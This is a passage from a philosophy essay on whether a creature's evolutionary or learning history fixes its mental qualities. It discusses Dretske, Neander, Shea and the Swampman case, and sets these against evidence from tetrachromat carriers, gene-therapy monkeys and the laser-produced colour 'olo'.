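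A function of this sort can outlast the ability to perform it. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we can say that something is wrong with the gland. If its function were whatever it can do now, its failure to secrete melatonin would not count as a malfunction.

Philosophers disagree about how far back to look for the selection that fixes a trait's function. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors for flying, but flippers are not for flying, so some theories count only recent selection. Many philosophers hold that learning, as well as natural selection, can confer functions, because within a single life it keeps some responses and drops others because of their effects.

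Philosophers introduced functions into the theory of content to fix a problem with a simple theory, on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a small fox causes Joan to believe that there is a cat in front of her. On the simple theory, beliefs of that type represent a cat or a small fox, so Joan's belief is true. The same applies to anything else that could cause the belief, so the theory leaves no room for error. If the state instead represents only what it has the function of responding to, a fox can cause it without being part of what it represents.

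### Dretske's blank dial

Dretske built a theory of experience on this idea in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995). McIntyre (1999) explains in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?* that Dretske starts from instruments. On Dretske's account, a system represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating, or providing information about, that property. A thermometer that reads below freezing for weeks may also indicate that sweater sales will rise, but nobody made it to do that, so it represents only temperature. A speedometer that reads 50 in a car travelling at 60 misrepresents the speed, because its design and calibration make that reading stand for 50. Selection and learning can give natural systems such functions without a designer.

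Experiences also represent things in this way. In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske argues that what an experience represents completely determines what it is like to have it. He uses "quale" for the represented property, so the quale of seeing a tomato is the red of the tomato, which is not in the perceiver. The perceiver's state has a different property, that of representing something as red, and this corresponds to a mental quality in Rosenthal's sense.

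Dretske distinguishes functions that a sensory system inherits through evolution, which he calls systemic, from functions that states acquire through learning. The inherited functions determine what experiences represent, and the acquired ones determine what thoughts represent. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, illustrates this with a child who sees a tree for the first time. She has the same experience as an adult looking from the same angle, but only the adult believes that it is a tree. Learning is like printing numbers on a blank speedometer dial whose needle already moves with the car's speed. The numbers make the needle's position usable. Most people can experience hundreds of colours but have concepts for only a few dozen.

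Evolution gave the visual system the function of representing some things that do not show up in experience. Some theories of vision propose that an early stage detects zero-crossings, mathematical markers of abrupt changes in brightness. Nobody can learn to form beliefs about their own zero-crossings, and zero-crossings don't look like anything. Dretske therefore counts an inherited representation as an experience only if its possessor could learn to form beliefs about what it represents. But learning does not determine what the experience is like, so his theory is a species version of the historical view.

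Dretske accepts that two physically identical heads can therefore differ in whether they contain a mind. In a passage McIntyre quotes, he writes that if their histories are relevantly different, "one is the seat of thought and experience, the other is not". Swampman has no inherited functions, so on this view he has no thoughts or experiences, and a tomato doesn't look any way to him.

Dretske knew that this is hard to believe, and he tried to make it easier. Some philosophers had told him that the result was inconsistent with materialism. He replied that two physically indistinguishable pieces of paper can be photographs of different people, if the people are twins. Being a picture of one twin is a legitimate physical property, but it depends on where the picture came from. The comparison shows that the view is coherent, but it doesn't make the view more plausible, because the two photographs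 look the same, and someone who believes that Swampman has experiences will say she meant this sort of sameness.

Dretske also argued that introspection is a poor guide to whether a person's duplicate would share her experience. To become aware that she is having a reddish experience, she needs the concept of red, and many philosophers accept that a person's concepts depend partly on things outside her head. Her confidence that her duplicate would share her experience may therefore rest on a concept the duplicate lacks. But Dretske also held that a person can see red without having the concept. If so, lacking the concept would not by itself prevent Swampman from having a reddish experience, only from noticing that it was reddish.

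McIntyre's own objection comes from Berkeley. The same water can feel cool to one hand and warm to the other, although it has only one temperature, so the two qualities cannot both be the temperature of the water. Dretske can reply that the two hands represent the water as having different temperatures and that at least one of them is wrong, like the speedometer that reads 50 at 60. This reply works only if there is a fact about what each experience ought to respond to, and on Dretske's theory that fact is historical.

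Other philosophers agree with Dretske that experiences are representations but disagree with him about the role of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) lists several, including Sydney Shoemaker and David Chalmers, who hold that exact duplicates must share their sensory qualities. Michael Tye proposed that some of Swampman's states represent things from the start, because they vary with his surroundings when conditions are optimal. So a theorist can identify qualities with what states represent and still hold that Swampman has them.

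### Neander's response functions

Dretske's definition is also less precise than it seems, since one state can indicate several things at once. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so downwards, into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Selection favoured the magnets for indicating both north and a lack of oxygen, so it doesn't settle which of the two is their function. If someone holds a bar magnet over the bacteria and leads them up to their deaths, whether the magnets' indication is wrong depends on which function they have.

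In work from 2013 and 2017, Neander dealt with such cases by asking what a system has the function of responding to. To respond to something is to be caused by it to do something else. If red things caused ancestral visual systems to go into a certain state, and selection favoured those systems partly for doing so, then that state represents red. Her definition has two clauses. A sensory state represents a thing, and not some link in the causal chain closer to the sense organ, if:

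1. selection favoured the system for producing that state in response to the thing; and
2. where selection also favoured responding to the closer link, it did so because this was a means of responding to the thing, and not the reverse.

A visual system reacts to a tomato by reacting to the light that the tomato reflects, but not the other way round. So the visual state represents the tomato's colour rather than the light arriving at the eye.

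Neander and Millikan both appeal to selection, yet they can disagree about which property a state represents. Paul Pietroski's invented example of the kimu shows this. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things trigger. Those with the mutation enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, because the snorf had to be absent for the climb to help. On Neander's theory, it represents red, because the kimu's eyes are sensitive to red and not to snorf.

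Pietroski points out that a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there. If what a state represents fixes its quality, Millikan's theory implies that the kimu have no reddish quality, even though they can tell red things from others. Yet someone could construct the kimu's quality space without considering the snorf. A defender of the historical view therefore has to say which part of the history matters, and for perceptual qualities Neander's choice seems much better.

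Neander added a further requirement, described in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget, 2020), that brings her close to Rosenthal. Some systems have the function of producing states whose similarities and differences mirror those among the things that trigger them. In such a system, each state represents the thing in the matching position. A state can therefore represent something that played no part in the system's past, such as Hume's missing shade of blue, which nobody has encountered but whose place among the other blues is clear. The result resembles a quality space joined to a history, since relations give each state its place and selection determines the function of the whole arrangement.

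However, it does not fit colour. Visual states for red and violet resemble each other more than either resembles the state for yellow. But red and violet surfaces each reflect light more like yellow surfaces than like each other. Neander accepted this mismatch and said that colour states represent ways of reflecting light through their response functions alone. Her theory then does not cover the missing shade, a case she thought too far-fetched to worry about. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that some neon colours, or even some everyday ones, may never have appeared while the human visual system was acquiring its functions.

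If one ordered surfaces by JNDs, as Rosenthal does, instead of by how they reflect light, the states would again mirror the surfaces, and perfectly, but only because the perceiver's own discriminations supply the order. It is hard to see how selection could have favoured her visual system for mirroring an order that it creates.

Neander allowed for conscious creatures whose states represent nothing, so her theory yields a historical view of qualities only when combined with Dretske's claim that what a state represents determines what it is like to be in that state.

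### Learning, survival and design

Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, accepts more sources of function than Dretske allows for experience. In his 2018 chapter *Functions for Representation*, he looks for outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and across a range of relevant conditions. His main example is reaching. If an experimenter moves the target while a person's eyes are jumping, the reaching hand corrects its course even though the person has not noticed the change. Someone who puts on prism goggles that shift everything 15 degrees to one side at first misses by nearly that amount, but becomes accurate again over a series of trials.

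The outcome must be robust, and some process must also have stabilised it, so that the system produces it now partly because of what it did before. Natural selection and learning from feedback can both do this, and Shea adds the survival of an individual organism. An *E. coli* bacterium swims straight until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and heads off in a random new direction. Past tumbles have helped keep this bacterium alive, so escaping harmful chemicals is one of its functions whatever its ancestors did. Shea counts survival as a source of functions only for organisms, because otherwise a leaking hose could acquire the function of emitting gas by poisoning everyone who came to mend it. A designer's intentions can also take the place of stabilisation.

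His last condition is that the system produces the outcome using inner parts that bear some usable relation to its surroundings. A part may vary reliably with something outside the system, or the relations among several parts may match the relations among several things outside it.

If qualities depended on functions of this broad kind, someone who learned to tell C from D last year could have qualities that her ancestors lacked. But Shea is explaining behaviour, and much of the processing he discusses is unconscious. Critics think his conditions may be too easy to meet even for representation. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light counts as minimally robust, so it would be rash to assume that everything that meets all three conditions has mental qualities.

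### The argument from error

The main reason for appealing to the past, as Joan's fox illustrates, is that a state's current dispositions include responses to mistaken triggers as well as correct ones, and nothing in those dispositions marks which triggers are mistaken. Past selection or learning can supply a standard for telling them apart.

Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, illustrates the point with hearts. Suppose a clot lodges in Lalor's coronary artery and he clutches his chest. At that moment an exact duplicate of him appears in a swamp, clutching its chest too. Something is wrong with Lalor's heart. We can say the same of the duplicate's heart if we compare it with human hearts, but the duplicate isn't human, and we could equally compare its heart with the organs of some alien species in which a blocked artery is normal.

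Ordinary errors, such as mistaking a white wall in red light for a red one, pose little problem for a present-capacity theorist. Bad lighting is temporary, so the perceiver's own perceptions in better light provide a standard. Permanent damage is a harder case because the perceiver has no better perceptions to serve as the standard.

### A crossed channel

In the perceiver from the first table, lights A, B and C produce states *a*, *b* and *c*, and lights D and E both produce *d*. She cannot tell *a* from *b* or *b* from *c*, but she can tell every other pair apart. Now suppose an injury crosses two channels in her visual system, so that B produces *c* and C produces *b*, and nothing else changes.

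Only two of her ten answers will be different. She can now tell A from B but can no longer tell A from C. She tells seven pairs apart, as many as before the injury, so she has not become worse at the test. Each of the three approaches gives a different account of what happens when she looks at B.

| | The quality of *c* | Is she seeing B wrongly? |
|---|---|---|
| **Historical view** | The same as before | Yes, because *c* has the function of responding to C |
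| **Rosenthal's view, on which stimuli identify qualities** | Now the quality that goes with B | No |
| **Purely relational view** | The same as before | No answer |

Rosenthal identifies a quality by the stimuli it enables a perceiver to distinguish. Before the injury, *c* enabled her to distinguish C from A and D, but now it enables her to distinguish B from A and D. If only her current discriminations matter, the same brain state has changed its quality, and it is accurate when B produces it.

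On a purely relational view, only the relations among states fix their qualities. Fleming and Shea (2024) describe a hypothesis of this kind, on which people experience each conscious sensory state in relation to other possible ones. The crossing changes none of these relations. State *b* still lies between *a* and *c*, and *c* is still next to *d*, so *c* keeps its quality. But because these relations do not involve lights, they cannot imply that any light is the wrong one.

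The historical and relational views therefore both imply that B now gives the perceiver the quality that C used to give her, so being sure of this is no reason to appeal to the past. History is needed only to claim that she is making a mistake. A present-capacity theorist can say that her vision has changed without becoming wrong, and can point to the seven pairs. The claim that she is mistaken is still tempting, because an injury caused the change.

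Counting pairs is not a reliable measure of how well she sees, though. Suppose the injury had merely joined B's channel to C's, so that both lights triggered *c* and nothing triggered *b*. She could then tell A from B, just as she can tell A from C, and her score would rise from seven pairs to eight. But B and C would now match exactly the same lights, so by Goodman's rule she would have three qualities, down from four. A theorist who wants to define errors by best performance has to decide whether she has improved. A historical theorist avoids this difficulty, because on that theory light B ought to trigger *b*, and it doesn't.

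### Functions without a past

Even if errors require functions, they may not require history, because some philosophers define functions without it. They want to avoid the verdict on Swampman, and some object that content fixed by the past would have no effects in the present.

Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, raises a different objection, that the etiological account of function is circular. The account says that the function of a person's heart depends on what earlier hearts did, which assumes that we already know which things are hearts. The natural way to identify hearts is by their function of pumping blood, but this relies on the notion of function that the account is meant to define.

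On his own account, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because pumping would contribute to fitness, and so does Swampman's heart. Only possibilities fairly close to the actual situation count. Wiggling one's ears would contribute to fitness if it killed every approaching predator, but that possibility is too remote to make it a function of ears. A state then represents something if carrying information about it would contribute to fitness.

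Try this on the crossed channel. It would help the perceiver if *c* carried information about C, as it used to. It would presumably help her about as much if *c* carried information about B, as it does now. Both claims satisfy the definition, so it does not tell us which light triggers *c* by mistake. Nanay holds that how close a possibility is depends on what one is trying to explain, but then whether she sees B wrongly would depend on somebody's interests. (He also applies the theory only to the states that guide actions directly, such as the one that represents the size and weight of a cup as someone reaches for it. He doesn't offer it as a theory of colour experience.)

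Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction, and he measures regularity across a population. This more clearly implies that the injured perceiver's *c* is malfunctioning if C triggers *c* in other people and *c* helps them. But the standard then comes from other people, and Rosenthal expects people's quality spaces to differ. Swampman belongs to no population unless resemblance is enough for membership. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the population may also extend into the past, in which case function still depends partly on history.

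Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that accounts that rely on an individual's own dispositions face a general problem. One of his targets is Timothy Schroeder, who holds that a state has the function of matching something if the system would correct the state when it failed to match. The visual system corrects nothing in a dark room or behind a blindfold, so if a state's function depends on actual conditions, visual states lose their content in those situations. Yet people whose optic nerves have been cut can still have visual imagery and hallucinations.

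Schroeder could answer that darkness only prevents the disposition from showing itself, just as a sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble because it would dissolve in standard conditions, without the film. Hundertmark then asks what makes conditions standard for a visual system. The likely answer is that the eyes are connected, the muscles work and there is enough light, so that everything operates as designed. But in biology, design means selection, so this answer depends on history again.

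This last step needs more argument, because standard conditions are not always historical. We can know that a lump of sugar is soluble without knowing where it came from. For a perceiver, the standard conditions could be those in which she discriminates best, which Young and colleagues already use for testing. This standard excludes darkness and blindfolds without referring to the past, but it does not exclude the crossed channel, because the perceiver tells seven pairs apart with or without the crossing. Of the standards considered so far, only history and comparison with other people can make her state an error.

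### How soon a new creature acquires functions

A defender of the historical view could soften the verdict on Swampman by allowing that he acquires functions quickly, but not every theory allows this. Dretske held that only evolution can give experiences their functions. On that view Swampman will never see red, although his descendants might. On Shea's account, he could begin to acquire functions as soon as something he did had helped him learn or survive.

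Lalor thinks a single act can be enough to give Swampman states with content. In his example, Swampman appears while Lalor is about to shoo away a fly, and Swampman starts to move his hand as Lalor does. If there is a fly near Swampman too, his eyes follow it, and what he sees keeps his hand moving. This feedback is a causal reason why the structures that control his behaviour persist, and Lalor thinks a historical theory should demand no more than that. Within a few eye movements, the edges of a tree come into focus, and Swampman has states that represent edges. He acquires content gradually, as he deals with one thing after another.

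Millikan and Neander deny that this is learning. In their view, learning has to start from basic perceptual capacities that evolution has already given functions, so Swampman can only do something that resembles learning, which Neander called replica-learning. Lalor calls the preference for evolution dogmatic. He argues that if feedback explains why a structure remains in place, it should not matter whether the explanation covers a few seconds or a million years. He still requires some contact with the world. On his view, Swampman's states would represent nothing if he were moved from planet to planet too fast to complete a single act of perception.

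Lalor leaves open in that paper whether such a creature would have any experience, but a later paper, *Intentionality and Qualia*, extends the dependence on surroundings to how colours look. Together, the two ideas imply that when Swampman first opens his eyes in front of light C, he is in exactly the state that Davidson would be in, but for an instant that state has no quality. The quality appears once his eyes settle and a little feedback arrives. His answer on the test would have been the same before and after. Such a brief gap is easier to accept than a lifetime without experience, but it still requires a difference in quality between two men whose brains match exactly.

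The argument from error is also weaker if functions can be acquired quickly. If a few seconds of feedback can give Swampman's *c* the function of responding to C, the same should be enough to give the injured perceiver's *c* the function of responding to B, so her mistake would end almost as soon as it began. A historical theorist could reply that an established function is harder to replace than a new one is to acquire, or that functions depend on a longer stretch of recent history. The theorist would then have to say how long a stretch, and no one could tell from the perceiver's ten answers when the mistake had ended, because they stay the same from the day of the injury onwards.

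## New discriminations that no selection produced

Papineau thinks imaginary creatures don't count as evidence. If he is right, it hardly matters how fast Swampman would acquire functions. In papers from 2001 and 2006, he too uses the comparison with water. People can imagine a world where some other substance fills the lakes, but this gives chemists no reason to doubt that the water here is H2O. Papineau takes teleosemantics to be a similar claim about what representation is in the actual world, where no Swampman has ever existed.

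He grants that real cases would be different, and Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, quotes him as saying that actual Swampmen would "present a real threat". Theorists could perhaps dismiss a few of them, much as chemists might decide that rare molecules of heavy water were never really water. But dismissing them would change what people say about actual things, so it would have to make the theory simpler or more unified. If the exceptions were common and dismissing them brought no such benefit, teleosemantics would be false.

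Papineau's concession is about what states represent, and he does not think that history determines what experiences are like. But the same test applies to the historical view of mental qualities. It requires a real perceiver whose ability to tell some things apart comes from neither selection among her ancestors nor her own learning. If a mental quality accompanies this ability, then history does not determine which quality it is.

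### The first creature of its kind

Peters argues that creatures like this must have existed, because representation had to begin somewhere. In a population of simple animals whose inner states represent nothing, a random mutation could give one animal a new state. If some feature of her surroundings reliably triggers the state, and it makes her behave in a way that helps her survive, she may have many offspring and pass it on. Her offspring would then have the state partly because of what it did for her, which would give it a selection history one generation long. On a historical theory, their state can therefore represent something but hers can't, although they all react in the same way to the same things.

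Peters answers the objection that traits evolve in tiny steps by arguing that a tiny step is enough, since some state must have been the first to represent anything. A defender of history might deny that there was a first such state and say that functions emerge gradually over generations, as species do. But then the offspring's state would represent slightly more than the mother's while doing exactly the same job, so the problem would be smaller but would remain. Every type of representation must have had a first bearer, so the mother is not a rare exception, like heavy water.

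Peters then applies the argument to theories like Dretske's, on which an experience consists in representing something in the right way. On such a theory, the first animal with the right inner state for experience had no experience, but her offspring did. Since they behaved alike, experience seems to have made no difference to what they did. Peters finds this unacceptable. Pain surely makes a person pull her hand off a hot plate, and if experience had no effects, it is hard to see why it evolved.

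This moves a little too quickly. If one person misses a meeting because of a train strike and another because she overslept, the strike is still what made the first one miss it. Similarly, experience could cause in the offspring what something else caused in their mother. But Dretske seems to have no different cause to cite in the mother's case, since the same kind of state has the same effects in both generations and only its ancestry differs. He can say that the past explains why the offspring have the state, but this doesn't give their experience a causal role now. Peters also reports Graham Macdonald's related point from 1989 that if the state represented nothing in the mother, then representing something cannot be what helped her, and it is hard to see how selection for representing could have started.

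The argument also applies to Rosenthal's qualities, whether or not they are conscious. If the mother can tell two stimuli apart without any qualities, whatever explains her ability should also explain her offspring's, and their qualities would explain nothing. This is a problem for anyone who defines qualities by their past perceptual role.

Tye's 1998 proposal about Swampman would give the mother's state content immediately if she is doing well in her surroundings. Peters replies with the case of a creature that wastes energy fleeing from a harmless slithery animal. Her state doesn't help her do well, so on Tye's proposal it represents nothing and is not conscious. If the slithery animals then catch a disease that would kill her, fleeing becomes useful and she becomes conscious, although nothing in her has changed. Tye later gave up the proposal and came to agree with Dretske about Swampman.

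### A genome from a random number generator

Nobody has watched Peters's first mother appear. Sebastián (2016), in *Functions and mental representation*, describes a way to make a human being without the relevant history. A computer generates random pairs of binary digits and translates each pair into one of the four letters of DNA. A machine builds the molecules, and a technician puts them into a cell that can grow into a whole organism. Nearly every attempt would fail, but one might by luck produce a genome like a human one, and Sebastián calls the resulting person Randoman. A clone of Davidson would inherit Davidson's history because somebody copied his DNA, but Randoman is not a copy of anyone.

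The cell is a product of evolution, but Sebastián replies that selection did not favour such cells for representing anything. He thinks people will find it harder to deny experience to Randoman than to Swampman, since Randoman grows up in the ordinary way and could go to school and get a doctorate. If Randoman felt nothing, most of the moral reasons not to experiment on him would disappear, and few people would accept that.

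This is a powerful appeal to intuition, but it doesn't meet Papineau's condition. Randoman breaks no law of nature, but he does not exist, and the odds against him are enormous. The historical theorist can also reply that Randoman could have acquired functions by learning during his childhood, which Swampman has had no chance to do on his first morning. Sebastián acknowledges this, and says he knows of no worked-out theory on which learning alone could produce those functions.

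### Women with a fourth type of cone

Porter (2019), in *Teleosemantics and Tetrachromacy*, discusses living people as possible examples of such new discriminations. Some people have four types of cone, the retinal cells that serve colour vision, instead of the usual three. Porter argues that those who can use the fourth type represent more colours than other people do, and that no selection process produced these extra representations.

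Researchers call the three usual types of cone S, M and L because they are most sensitive to short, middle and long wavelengths. A single cone can respond equally to a dim light at the wavelength it is most sensitive to and a brighter light at another, so colour vision depends on comparing the responses of different types. This is why people with ordinary vision have metamers, which are physically different lights that look the same. For example, a pure orange light looks the same as a suitable mixture of red and green light because M cones respond equally to both, as do L cones, and S cones hardly respond to either.

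The genes for the M and L pigments are on the X chromosome. In about 6 per cent of men, one of these pigments is most sensitive at an unusual wavelength, which causes a mild colour deficiency. A woman can carry the gene for such a pigment on one X chromosome and the usual genes on the other. Each of her cones uses only one of the two chromosomes, at random, so she has four types of cone. About 12 per cent of women are carriers, according to *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy* (Jordan, Deeb and colleagues, 2010).

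Jordan and colleagues looked for carriers among the mothers of children with the deficiency. They recruited 24 women who carried the most common kind, in which the M pigment has shifted towards L, and first asked them to match an orange light with mixtures of red and green. One woman, labelled cDa29, did not accept any match.

Refusing a match shows only what someone is willing to say, so the researchers gave a stricter test to 18 of the 24, along with 7 carriers of the rarer kind and 22 people who were not carriers. Each trial showed three 150-millisecond flashes, two of pure orange and one of a mixture, and the participant had to pick the odd one out. The trials covered 90 combinations of mixture proportions and orange brightness. White noise played through headphones covered the clicks of the shutters. cDa29 made no mistakes and was the fastest participant, while everyone else slowed down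 and made mistakes near the usual match. She did just as well two months later.

Nine of the carriers also rated how different 15 painted discs looked from one another. Some pairs of discs should match for people with ordinary vision but look different to the women's colour-deficient sons. Four of the nine, including cDa29, separated the discs along the extra dimension that their sons use, and none of the 16 comparison participants did. The other three of these four women made mistakes with the flashes, so only cDa29 passed every test.

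A fourth cone is therefore not enough to produce new discriminations. cDa29's unusual pigment peaks about 12 nanometres away from her L pigment, a wide gap, but another carrier with a gap of 11 nanometres showed no special ability. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* suggests that in most carriers the cortex probably never turns the extra signal into a usable comparison. On the present-capacity view, these women have no extra qualities, even though they have a fourth cone.

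The rarity of the ability also supports Porter's claim that selection didn't produce it. Jordan and colleagues think that if the shifted pigment gives anyone an advantage in seeing colours, it may be the sons rather than the mothers. In their later review, *Tetrachromacy* (2019), Jordan and Mollon call it implausible that an additional colour pathway evolved to benefit such a small minority. They estimate that 3.9 million people in Britain carry genes for hybrid pigments, but only 48,585 have the ideal 12-nanometre gap.

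### New colours or finer shades

cDa29's quality space must contain two qualities where most people's has one, because she can tell the orange light from every mixture. This leaves open whether she sees a colour that other people cannot imagine or only finer shades of familiar ones. The philosopher C. L. Hardin doubted that she saw new colours, and complained that nobody had asked her about the quality of her experience. The researchers did ask whether the test field looked patchy, and she said that it didn't.

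Newall (2025), in *What is it like to be a tetrachromat?*, argues that cDa29 sees at least one new colour. As the proportion of green in the mixture increases, ordinary viewers see a smooth series of colours from red through orange and yellow to green. Since the series has no gaps, the colour that cDa29 sees in the pure orange light cannot fit between two of its members. Newall concludes that it must be a new colour in addition to the familiar ones, much as red and green are additions to the blues and yellows that a red-green colour-blind person sees.

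The conclusion does not quite follow. The series includes every hue between red and green, but not every familiar colour. Ordinary viewers also see colours such as pale orange and pink, so the pure light might look orange to cDa29 and the mixtures slightly pinker or paler. In an earlier study by Jordan and Mollon, one woman who refused the match said that the mixture turned pink when she added red, and another said that it was "simply the wrong kind of orange". Newall thinks that they were using old words for new colours, as a child might if she had learned "orange" from oranges and could see something extra in them.

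The painter Concetta Antico is the best-known woman said to have this ability, and she uses familiar colour words for what she sees, reporting lilac and emerald in what others call grey. Newall takes her words the same way. He adds that she and others complain that clothes clash when other people think they match, which would be odd if they saw only slightly different shades. But the evidence about Antico is weaker than that about cDa29. Kimberly Jameson and colleagues compared her with only three other people, and Jordan and Mollon point out that the colours were shown on an ordinary monitor. Such a screen mixes three lights chosen to suit three types of cone, so it can't be used for the test that cDa29 passed.

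Newall has a better argument, based on the number of dimensions in which colours vary. If cDa29's colours vary in four dimensions instead of the usual three, nobody could assign each of them a different familiar colour while keeping neighbouring colours close together, just as nobody could flatten a thick book onto one page while keeping every point distinct and next to its neighbours. The disc test suggests that she has the extra dimension, though the evidence comes from one person and a small set of stimuli.

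The historical view might allow a state to represent a finer shade of orange through Neander's rule about matching positions, because the shade, like Hume's missing shade of blue, has a clear place in an established order. The rule could not cover a new dimension, because the old order has no empty place for it.

### A new pigment for monkeys and mice

cDa29 has had her four types of cone all her life. In an experiment on adult squirrel monkeys, Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009), in *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, added the missing pigment themselves. Male squirrel monkeys have only two types of cone and are red-green colour-blind. The researchers injected a virus carrying the human gene for the L pigment behind the retinas of two males that they had already tested for more than a year. They estimate that 15 to 36 per cent of the monkeys' M cones then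 made the new pigment.

In the colour test, a monkey had to touch a coloured patch of dots among grey dots. A correct touch earned juice, and a wrong one led to a wait of two or three seconds. Before treatment, both monkeys could find blue and yellow patches but failed with a certain blue-green and a certain red-violet, even at the strongest colours the test allowed. About 20 weeks after the injections, the monkeys began to find these patches too, though they needed stronger colours than a female with three types of cone did. They could also tell the blue-green from the red-violet directly. The improvement lasted for more than two years. Untreated males continued to fail, and a monkey given an earlier, ineffective version of the injection showed no change after a year.

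The improvement came at about the time when other work had shown that such genes become highly active. Mancuso and colleagues infer that the monkeys' brains did not need rewiring. The new pigment may simply have split an existing comparison between S and M cones into two slightly different ones. The review *Plasticity in perception* leaves open how much the monkeys relied on existing pathways and how much their visual systems recalibrated.

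*Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision* raises a more basic doubt, that a monkey might pass the test without seeing any new colour. The pigment reached only part of the retina, so the monkey might compare how a patch looks through treated and untreated areas. It would still have gained a discrimination, but one that required no new colour quality. Mancuso and colleagues themselves say that nobody can know whether the monkeys have new sensations of red and green.

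Genetically engineered mice provide a similar case, but without an operation in adulthood. In 2007, Gerald Jacobs and colleagues gave mice the human gene for the L pigment. Jordan and colleagues report that some females with both this pigment and the mouse's own M pigment could tell apart wavelengths in the red-green range, which mice normally cannot.

For a historical theorist, the mice are harder to explain than the monkeys. About two thirds of female squirrel monkeys have and use three types of cone, so selection may have shaped the species' visual circuits partly to serve those females. A treated male could then have inherited circuits with the right function and lacked only the pigment. Wild mice include no such females, so selection could not have prepared their circuits for the human pigment in a similar way.

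### Olo

In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) produced a new colour without changing anyone's cones. M cones respond to a range of wavelengths that overlaps with the ranges of L and S cones, so any ordinary light that affects M cones also affects at least one of the other types. To stimulate M cones alone, the researchers first mapped the type of each cone in a small area of a person's retina. Then they tracked the eye's tiny movements and aimed about 100,000 small doses of laser light per second at only the M cones. They call the colour that pure M activity would produce "olo".

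The researchers estimate that only about a third of the light absorbed by cones was absorbed by the targeted cone. Even so, the five subjects, all with ordinary colour vision, reported a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen. Three of the five had co-written the paper, so their descriptions deserve some caution, but the researchers did not rely on descriptions alone.

The subjects adjusted a second patch of light until it matched the colour from the laser, and made 222 matches to olo and other colours. They all had to dilute olo with white before they could match it with the closest pure spectral light. Pure spectral lights have the most saturated colours that ordinary light can produce, so olo must lie beyond them. On control trials mixed in at random, the system aimed each dose two cones away from its target, and the colour shifted back towards the laser's ordinary colour. The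 subjects could also tell which way a red line was tilted on an olo background when the doses were on target, but could only guess when they were not.

Olo is less radical than the new colour Newall attributes to cDa29. It extends a familiar direction, from grey through pale blue-green to vivid blue-green, past its usual end, but doesn't add a dimension.

The olo case also raises a question about what counts as an ability on the present-capacity view. If the relevant abilities depend on which patterns of light at the eye lead to different inner states, then everyone with ordinary vision could already distinguish olo before the laser existed, just as Swampman could tell C from D before he opened his eyes. The laser only supplied a pattern that sunlight and lamps cannot. A quality space built using only ordinary lights would then leave out some of the qualities a person is capable of having.

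### What has no history

These cases differ in which part of the perceiver is new.

| Case | Receptors | The rest of the visual system | Opportunity to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peters's first mother** | Inherited or newly mutated | Inherited, except for the new state | None needed |
| **Randoman** | From a random genome | From a random genome | A childhood |
| **cDa29** | Inherited, in a rare combination | Inherited | Decades |
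| **Treated monkeys** | Some contain a human pigment | Inherited, from a species with some three-cone females | Months of rewarded tests |
| **Engineered mice** | Some contain a human pigment | Inherited, from two-cone ancestors | Since birth |
| **Olo** | Ordinary | Ordinary | Little, if any |

Every actual perceiver has a visual system with a long evolutionary history, and even the new receptors have a history of some kind. cDa29's unusual pigment runs in families, and the monkeys' new pigment comes from a gene that evolved in another species. In cDa29's case, only the use of four types of cone together lacks a history, and in the case of olo, only a pattern of activity does. Porter is right that these are actual cases of something like Swampman, but the resemblance is limited to particular states, so the historical theorist has a good reply.

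The reply relies on what Millikan calls derived functions. Sebastián explains that a state that selection never favoured can still have a function if it comes from a device that selection favoured for producing such states. In Millikan's example, a chameleon sits on a background that no chameleon has encountered before. Its skin takes on a new pattern, whose function is to match that background, because the mechanism in the skin is for matching backgrounds. If the human visual system is for turning differences between cone signals into differences between states, then olo and cDa29's extra states have functions too, even though they are new.

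This reply works well for olo, because the subjects' visual systems compared cone signals as they always do but received an extreme input. Oddly, though, it implies that the state has the function of responding to a blue-green more saturated than any ordinary light or surface can produce, so the state could never be accurate outside the laboratory. This is also awkward for Berger and Rosenthal, whose standard of accuracy requires a matching colour in a physical object.

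cDa29 is a harder case, because it is not clear how broadly to describe what her visual system is for. If its function is to compare S, M and L signals, her extra comparison falls outside it. If its function is to compare whatever types of cone it has, her extra comparison falls within it. The anatomy gives some support to the broader description. In the centre of the retina, certain cells compare the signal from a single cone with the pooled signals of its neighbours. Such a cell becomes sensitive to a new pigment as soon as the cone at its centre contains one, without any special wiring. However, a mechanism can be able to handle new pigments without selection having favoured it for doing so. Mancuso and colleagues suggest that their treatment repeated what happened when primates first evolved three-cone vision, when a new pigment exploited circuits that were already there. If so, the first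 primate to see the difference between red and green was a real case of Peters's first mother, and her circuits had evolved for something else.

The broader description also weakens the historical view. If the visual system has the function of using whatever cone signals it receives, we would have to look at which cones cDa29 has now, how they connect and what she can tell apart to find out which qualities she has. Her ancestry would determine that she has qualities, but not which ones. History would still matter for Swampman, who has no ancestry, but the two views would give nearly the same answers for everyone else.

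They would no longer differ about the perceiver with the crossed channel, for instance. If the function of her visual system is to use whatever signals arrive, it is performing that function when B triggers *c*, so she is not seeing B wrongly. A historical theorist could cover both cases by saying that the function is to use new signals while keeping the old assignments, but so far the only evidence for such a function is that it gives the desired answers.

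### Whether learning could supply the function

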